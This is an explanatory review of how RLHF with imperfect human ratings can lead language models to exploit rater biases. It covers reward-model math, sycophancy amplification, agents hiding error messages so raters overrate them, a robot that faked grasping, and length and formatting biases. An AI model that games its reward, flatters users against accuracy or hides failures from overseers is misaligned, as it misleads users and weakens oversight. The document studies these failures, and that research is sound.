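# Whether Models Trained on Imperfect Human Ratings Learn to Exploit Rater Blind Spots

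## How do human ratings train a model, and where do raters go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People can usually say which of two answers is better even when they cannot explain why, and RLHF uses those choices to train the model. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is still a standard step in building chat assistants.

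Ratings are an imperfect guide to quality because raters tend to favour answers that are long, confident or flattering, and they miss mistakes they lack the time or information to check. "Rater" here means any paid annotator, end user or stand-in model whose judgement is used in training. A rater blind spot is a class of outputs that raters consistently rate too high or too low. An exploit is a learned behaviour that uses a blind spot to raise ratings without improving the output.

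The worry that training teaches models to exploit blind spots rests on four claims: raters are biased, the automatic scorer built from their ratings inherits the bias, the trained model exploits it, and people are misled as a result. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Developers can correct a bias in the ratings before it reaches the model, and a model can exploit a flaw in its scorer with output that would not fool a human reader.

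### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

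Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those later stages. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers token by token. Imitation never shows the model which of its own answers are worse than others, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen response need not be correct. It only has to seem better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

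Asking a person to judge every output during training would cost too much, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model altered to give a single number for a prompt and response. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

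P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In this formula, the reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose A over B 60 times in 100, the odds are 60 to 40 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A split of 75 to 25 gives 1.10, a split of 90 to 10 gives 2.20, and an even split gives zero. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its gaps match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so a 60 to 40 split gives the same gap of 0.41 whether raters prefer A for its accuracy or its length.

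In the final stage the model, now called the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Too much of this pushes the policy towards text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

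where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The symbol β stands for optimisation pressure: a larger β makes drift cheaper and lets the policy chase reward further. (Lambert uses β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse of its meaning here.) The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × r) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

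Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges that last formula to express a response's reward in terms of how much the best policy raises its probability. The reward r equals (1/β) times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that works directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, but rater errors in those pairs still affect training.

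In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, so the optimisation pressure comes from selection instead of training, and it increases with N.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became the template, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Training recipes have since grown, and according to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds, and their makers do not publish the full details.

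### True, human and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that tend to be lumped together as "reward". The true reward measures what the developer wants, such as a correct program. Determining it takes experts, often several, with no time limit, so it is too expensive to use at scale. The human reward is the rating an actual rater gives, usually alone and in a hurry. The training reward is the score that training maximises, which in most pipelines is a reward model's prediction of the human reward. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true reward.

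Reward hacking does not always deceive people. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarising system whose training reward was ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The system scored well, but its summaries were barely readable, so anyone could see the failure and reject them. The problem is worse when the human reward rises with the training reward but the true reward does not, because people then approve bad outputs. This should also be harder for a model to learn. Training optimises the training reward directly and the human reward only indirectly, so an exploit that works on the reward model must also work on people. It may well do so, since the reward model learned from people, but that needs testing on real evaluators, as Wen and colleagues went on to do.

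A model knowingly deceives, in the sense used here, when it says or implies something it represents as false because the false belief this produces brings reward. The three rewards cannot show whether this has happened, since a confident wrong answer earns the same scores whether or not the model represents the right answer internally. The evidence has to come from the model's internals or from its behaviour in other settings.

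An early experiment shows that a model can fool people with no sign that it means to. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The method worked well on many tasks. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took an evaluator less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that viewpoint.

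The human reward and the training reward favoured moving the hand in front of the object, but the true reward did not. Trial and error is enough to explain how the policy learned this. At some point the hand made the movement, evaluators approved, and training made it more common. Nothing in the account suggests that the policy represented the evaluators or their beliefs. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let evaluators judge depth.

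### Random and systematic error

Christiano and colleagues built rater mistakes into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. Suppose careful raters would choose A over B 60% of the time. If they guess on a tenth of the comparisons, the rate falls to 59% and the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.36. A still has the higher reward, and collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

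Systematic error does not average out in this way. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The correct reward gap between the answers is zero, but as comparisons accumulate, the observed rate converges on 60% rather than 50%. Its standard error is about five percentage points with 100 comparisons and about half a point with 10,000. More data only gives the reward model a more precise estimate of the wrong gap, 0.41, which optimisation can then enlarge.

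Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. When Wen and colleagues had student programmers judge whether programs were correct, different students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If the students had erred independently, any two students' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 squared). The much higher correlation suggests that they made some of the same mistakes.

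Such shared mistakes have several causes, the most familiar being lack of time, and the remedy depends on the cause. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. People in a hurry rely on shortcuts. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, for example, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. A program that handles easy cases but breaks on large numbers would pass their tests. More time or better tools should reduce such errors.

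More time would not have helped the people watching the robot hand, because the picture lacked the information they needed. The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* examines what goes wrong when training rewards observations that look good to a person instead of good outcomes. One result is "deceptive inflation", in which performance looks better than it is. A rater who judges a summary without reading the original document has much the same problem as the robot's evaluators. The useful remedy is to give raters the missing information, as the white lines did.

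Taste is harder to classify. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chat models, and asks which is better. No fact settles the question. A rater who likes the more ornate poem has reported a preference accurately, and that preference is an error only if the developer wanted something else. This makes taste the most disputable of the causes, since one developer may see a preference for warmth as a bias while another wants it in the product. Taste causes trouble because a single score has to cover honesty, tone, format and length, so a pleasing tone can make up for a lapse in accuracy. Preferences also drift over time and depend on how someone frames the choice.

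A rater's temporary state may also affect their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful or distressing working conditions shift what annotators reward. A reward model fits the average over all the states its raters were in. If those states vary around a stable judgement, their effects fade as labels accumulate. If strain is widespread and pushes choices in one direction, it shifts the average, and raters working under the same conditions will still agree with one another. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but it has not yet been tested. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from ranking ordinary chat responses.

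### Who does the rating

Companies buy much of their human preference data from vendors who manage paid annotators. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and detailed written instructions. Buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The annotators can receive training and follow a rubric, but they have no personal stake in the conversations they judge.

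Users rate responses during ordinary use, by choosing between two shown side by side or by pressing thumbs up or down. Some companies train later models on these votes, while others only use them to compare models. Users know what they were hoping for, which a hired annotator has to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may lack the information to judge the response. They also judge replies to their own opinions. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

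Other models now do a growing share of the work of rating responses. According to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, only people could give reliable feedback until GPT-4-class models arrived. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the first documented large-scale use of model feedback, a model compares two responses against a written principle and records which one fits it better. More recent pipelines have a model grade each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. The mix of human and model labels used to train the newest commercial models is not public.

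Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated data has low noise and high bias. Human annotators differ, so some of their errors cancel, but one judge model labelling a million pairs tends to repeat the same error wherever the same feature appears. "Low bias" is a comparison with model-generated data, not a measurement, and human raters still make the shared mistakes described above.

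A judge model can pick up human blind spots because it learned from human writing and usually from human ratings. If it learned from people to favor confident answers, it will train the next model to give them. Like a human rater, it may also see only a summary and not the document behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting training target as a compressed version of one model's approximation of human values, which carries over that model's blind spots and linguistic habits. The survey argues for this claim but does not measure it. Judge models also add faults of their own. Studies that Lambert reviews found that they are inconsistent and tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

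Developers do not need human raters when a program can test the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. These tests keep tone and length from affecting the score, but they cover only what the program checks. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer scores a lucky guess with invented reasoning as highly as a sound derivation.

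## Why does training enlarge a small rater error instead of averaging it out?

Collecting more comparisons averages out random rater errors, but systematic ones remain in the reward model as a gap between the scores of different responses. Training then multiplies the probability of high-scoring responses, so a mild preference among raters can become something the model does most of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training enlarges a small rater error. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The paper studies a narrow form that is easy to score, in which a user's message conveys a false belief and the response either endorses or corrects it. The central results hold for any behaviour that a response either shows or lacks, such as excessive length or false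 confidence.

### The reweighting formula

The policy that maximises penalised reward multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results. To see why no other policy does better, write π₀ for the base policy, the model as it stood before this stage, and π* for the reweighted one:

π*(response) = π₀(response) × exp(βr) / Z

The scaling factor Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = (1/β) × [ln(π*/π₀) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any policy π,

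average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is π*. Real training only approximates this optimum because models have limited capacity and developers stop after a limited number of steps.

Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln 1.5, so the reweighting multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. At β = 1, the odds go from 30:70 to 45:70, and agreement rises to 39%. At β = 5, the multiplier is about 7.6, and agreement rises to 76%.

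The raters' split stays at 60 to 40 throughout, but the objective does not reward the policy for matching it. Each further unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. The table shows the share of agreeing responses in this case and in two variations.

| β | Base 30%, raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Base 1%, same raters | Base 30%, raters prefer correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
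| 1 | 39% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 2.2% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% | 0.7% |

Best-of-N sampling can act even faster. If the reward model always ranks agreement above correction, the user sees a correction only when all N draws are corrections. If each draw has a 70% chance of being a correction, the chance that all eight are is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so agreement reaches 94%. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so a 51 to 49 preference would give the same 94% if it produced the same ranking. Real scores also vary with other qualities of the response, so a small gap determines which response is chosen less often.

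### When a behaviour grows

Let g equal 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. For any prompt, Shapira and colleagues prove that

share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the base model's own responses. It is positive when responses that show the behaviour tend to carry larger weights exp(βr), and the behaviour grows in exactly those cases. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with a power of the response's reward rank in place of the exponential weight.

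If p is the behaviour's share under the base model, m₁ the average weight of responses that show it and m₀ the average weight of the rest, the share changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. In the example at β = 5, with the reward for correction set to zero, p is 0.3, m₁ is 7.59, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.98. Agreement therefore rises by 0.21 × 6.59 / 2.98, or about 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

When pressure is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the gap in mean reward between the two groups. This approximation gives a rise of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact 9.1. For small β, the direction of the change therefore depends only on whether agreement receives a higher reward than correction on average.

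Rater bias produces the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the mean gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. In this ideal case, reward learning copies the bias at its original size, and all of the enlargement comes from optimisation.

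A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive mean gap, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided losses. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing responses to corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters still choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the mean gap is slightly negative, at −0.09. The negative gap offers little protection in practice, because at β = 1 the reweighting nearly eliminates the absurd responses and agreement still rises from 30% to 37%.

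Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper constructs a case with four responses in which raters favor agreement but the best-fitting reward penalizes it. It also proves that the reward gap has the same sign as the bias if the bias is large enough relative to the misfit. For example, if all the choice probabilities are between 10% and 90%, a 60 to 40 bias towards agreement guarantees a positive gap as long as the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

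Reward models trained on limited data may enlarge a bias before optimisation begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on responses that differed in one superficial feature at a time. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper traces part of the problem to small imbalances in the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a similar effect in image recognition, where classifiers have exaggerated the links between gender and activity in their training images.

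### When nothing grows, and when the direction reverses

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected from amplification if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. This protection depends on how rare the behaviour is and how strong the training pressure (β) is. In the table, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches only 7% at β = 5 but 37% at β = 10. Only a behaviour with zero probability under the base model is safe at every β.

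Optimisation reduces sycophancy when correct answers receive more reward, as the last column of the table shows. The same optimisation pressure that amplifies raters' errors also amplifies their good judgement, so a developer who weakens it to limit sycophancy loses some of that benefit. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the growth in sycophancy and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

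A few very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of the shift as pressure increases. Suppose every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 3. Agreement has a much higher mean reward, and its share rises from 30% to 49% at β = 1. But the exponential weight on the corrections that earn 3 grows fastest, so agreement falls to 39% at β = 2 and below 10% at β = 3.

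Swapping the two groups gives the more worrying case. Agreement falls to 16% at β = 1, then rises to 64% at β = 3 because of a few very appealing sycophantic answers. A developer who compared mean rewards, or tested only at low β, would expect sycophancy to fall.

Ordinary accuracy checks on a reward model can miss the same problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, in which the worst appears 2% of the time but earns the highest reward because of a spurious feature. Reward and quality still correlate positively over the base model's usual output, but optimisation then shifts probability to the rare bad response.

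### Gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, score agreement with the user higher than accuracy. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average scores of the two groups.

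The three reward models scored agreement higher than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and scored correction higher on most prompts. The rate for agreement was similar across the three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply than when they offered a hesitant guess. Optimising a model against these reward models would make it more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and the overall result depends on which questions people ask.

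The instructions may also have changed the style of the responses, making supportive answers warmer, shorter or less hedged than accurate ones. The comparison did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for encouraging language rather than for agreement. Commercial reward models are often much larger, and their makers do not publish comparable figures.

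A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so the result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's responses to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but one pair of models is too little evidence to determine how much of the sycophancy in deployed assistants comes from ratings.

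### Raters who cannot see everything

The raters in the 30% example see both answers in full and prefer the wrong one. Raters can also reward bad behaviour because they never see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this second case, in which a rater sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the agent by the value expected under that belief. Training then maximises this apparent value.

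The overestimation error of a policy is the average amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counting only the cases where it does. The underestimation error counts the shortfalls in the same way. The paper uses them to define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value.

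Suppose an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, so normal logging has a true value of 0.2, which the rater judges correctly. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure is then worth −1.1, because the user lacks the information needed to fix it, and the true value falls to 0.16.

A failed installation now leaves no trace in the log. The rater thinks the agent probably never tried, which is worth 0, but sees a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The silent log therefore scores −0.22, and the apparent value of hiding errors is 0.51. Training favours this behaviour, called deceptive inflation, unless the rater is more than 91% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

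Overjustification happens when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose another installation always succeeds but prints nothing by default, and the agent can add a long log that annoys the user, lowering the true value from 1 to 0.7. A rater who thinks silence is as likely to mean a skipped job as a finished one scores the silent run at 0.5 and the logged run at 0.7, so the agent learns to print the log. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

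At least one of the two failures must appear whenever the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result also covers DPO, since DPO fits the same judgements.

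Even a method that knew exactly what the rater believed could fail. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so collecting more comparisons would not reveal the value of an installation with suppressed errors. In all four toy cases with simulated raters, standard RLHF learned a worse policy than the best available. A version that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck.

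An agent can be "deceptive" in this sense without representing the impression it creates as false. The theorem requires only that ratings reward that impression, as they did for the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object.

### What overoptimisation experiments measured

Before these results, the standard evidence that optimisation can backfire came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

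The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, best-of-N followed the curve

gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

which peaks at d = a/(2b). The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. The researchers chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results with N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline, and the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

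Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to reward models failing on outputs unlike those they were trained on, for instance by continuing to reward length after extra length has stopped helping. They show that random noise alone would not cause it: if the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward keeps rising, but by less than the score. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the true reward rises half as much as the score.

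The experiment could not measure rater error because the gold model's labels counted as the truth, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The decline shows a reward model diverging from its labels. If a reward model copied biased raters perfectly, their ratings would not decline this way. In the 30% example, raters' approval rises along with agreement all the way to 96%, so a developer who watched only ratings would see steady improvement.

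Later work has found the same decline in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell as N increased, until the researchers added a penalty for unfamiliar responses. This fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of real harm than a decline in GPT-4's judgements, because each problem has a known answer.

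The rise and fall is only one possible pattern, however. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The theorem allows all four patterns, although the abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which a reward model adds the same constant to every score. The scores are all wrong, but the model still ranks responses correctly. The damage depends on which responses the error favours, as in Shapira and colleagues' covariance.

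The KL penalty is also a weaker safeguard than many had assumed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, a policy can earn unlimited reward with almost no drift from the original model and no gain in quality. It can do this by producing an extreme output very occasionally. The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, in which case the penalty can work. But that guarantee also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and a bias towards endorsing false beliefs violates this condition.

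In the most recent revision, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much more data can help. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the labels. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the policy was allowed to drift far enough to use them. By that rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 22%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model, and the experiments did not include human raters or actual policy training.

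Aouad and colleagues also randomly flipped about a third of the labels and found the same growth pattern, with a slightly looser fit. They did not test errors in a consistent direction, which collecting more labels does not remove.

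## Do models learn length, formatting and confidence in place of correctness?

A model can lengthen an answer, add bold text or remove a "perhaps" far more easily than it can get a difficult fact right. If ratings reward both these changes and correctness, the model is likely to learn the changes first. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about formatting. Most studies of such features cover only one or two of the steps from rater to reward model to trained policy.

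### How much of the early gains came from length

Early RLHF models wrote longer answers after training than before it, and most developers treated this as a side effect. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels came from votes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a model wrote both the good and the bad replies as instructed. Training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

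The researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, so that greater length could not explain an improvement. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% figure is unreliable because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few bins held answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers to about 120 tokens, the share was 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to grow.

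In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges in these comparisons were language models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length seems to have changed something else as well, and the researchers suggest that the KL penalty steered the model towards more descriptive answers instead of repetitive ones.

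The preference labels were only mildly biased towards length. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models were much more biased, with scores that correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively among eight answers to the same prompt. They learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions followed length whether or not those predictions were right. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the labels 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always picking the longer answer. Much of the increase in length bias therefore happened before policy training began.

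Raters who favored longer answers were not necessarily making a mistake, because in ordinary comparisons the longer answer often contains more information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* separated length from information by rewriting answers to be wordier without adding substance. Preference models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, and their choices often conflicted with those of the human majority. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 votes for shorter answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. In each case, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The researchers selected these votes deliberately, so they do not show how common such votes are, but they show that a reward model that simply follows length will contradict many of the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent.

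There is good evidence that the small models of 2023 learned to write longer answers from reward models that favored length. The reward models reflected the raters' preferences less closely, because they learned a preference for longer answers from raters who preferred fuller ones.

### Newer reward models can penalise verbose answers

Developers responded by curating preference data so that length would no longer predict the preferred answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current rankings, on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer of about 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

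| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct answer was verbose reflects the answer's length, and it would presumably have preferred verbose wrong answers too. The four newer models were instead better at identifying the correct answer when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the same solution was wordier.

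Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to attempts to remove the old bias. That is plausible, but the five models differ in architecture and training data as well as in how their makers treated length, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since a 477-word solution to a school maths problem wastes the reader's time, but the penalty becomes an error when it is large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

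Whether scores rise or fall with length also depends on the task. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A positive correlation may be justified there, because fuller responses to open-ended requests can be better.

Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of a set of general prompts and found that the correlation between score and length within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models. Singhal and colleagues used different prompts and models, but their earlier figures of 0.55 to 0.72 clearly do not describe current reward models. Length bias may also reduce accuracy only slightly. In best-of-64 sampling on GSM8K, removing the length signal from the reward models raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

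Other evidence suggests that style affects newer reward models less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results on a test with easy, normal and hard comparisons. These tiers match those of RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons set style against quality. On the hard tier, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 49.3% in the previous version and 86.5% in the new one. This is the same Skywork-Llama-8B that lost 7.5 points on verbose maths answers, so a large general improvement can coexist with a new error in one setting. In a separate experiment, Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting a single feature can also redirect optimisation pressure to others.

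Fein and colleagues measured reward models but did not train policies on them. It is an open question whether the reversed bias now produces models that are too terse, though their best-of-64 result suggests that any such effect on maths is modest.

### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in lists, bold text, emojis, links and exclamation marks. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for those they rejected, and more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. When GPT-4 judged answers to another set of prompts, it favoured most of these features more strongly than people did. It also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

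These averages don't show whether people like the formatting or the content that comes with it, so the researchers made pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. Several open reward models chose bold text more than 95% of the time, but their preferences for other features varied widely. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, chose the version with bold text 98% of the time but the version with a list only about half the time.

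*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found less cause for concern with list formatting than with length. In a sample of the training data for its reward models, when only one answer was structured as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of matched pairs, and the human majority disagreed with them about 15% of the time, compared with more than 50% for jargon and for vague claims. The reward models had apparently learned a preference for structure that people share, at about the same strength. Whether people are right to prefer structure is a question about taste, and the reward models did not create that problem.

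Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the later steps most clearly, by planting a bias in preference data. They started with data that contained no examples of the relevant formatting, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer won. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose the bold version in 88% of matched pairs, up from 57.5%. The same share of list pairs raised its choice of lists from 51% to 77.5%. A bias this easy to plant could also enter by accident, through one vendor's instructions or a batch of answers from one model.

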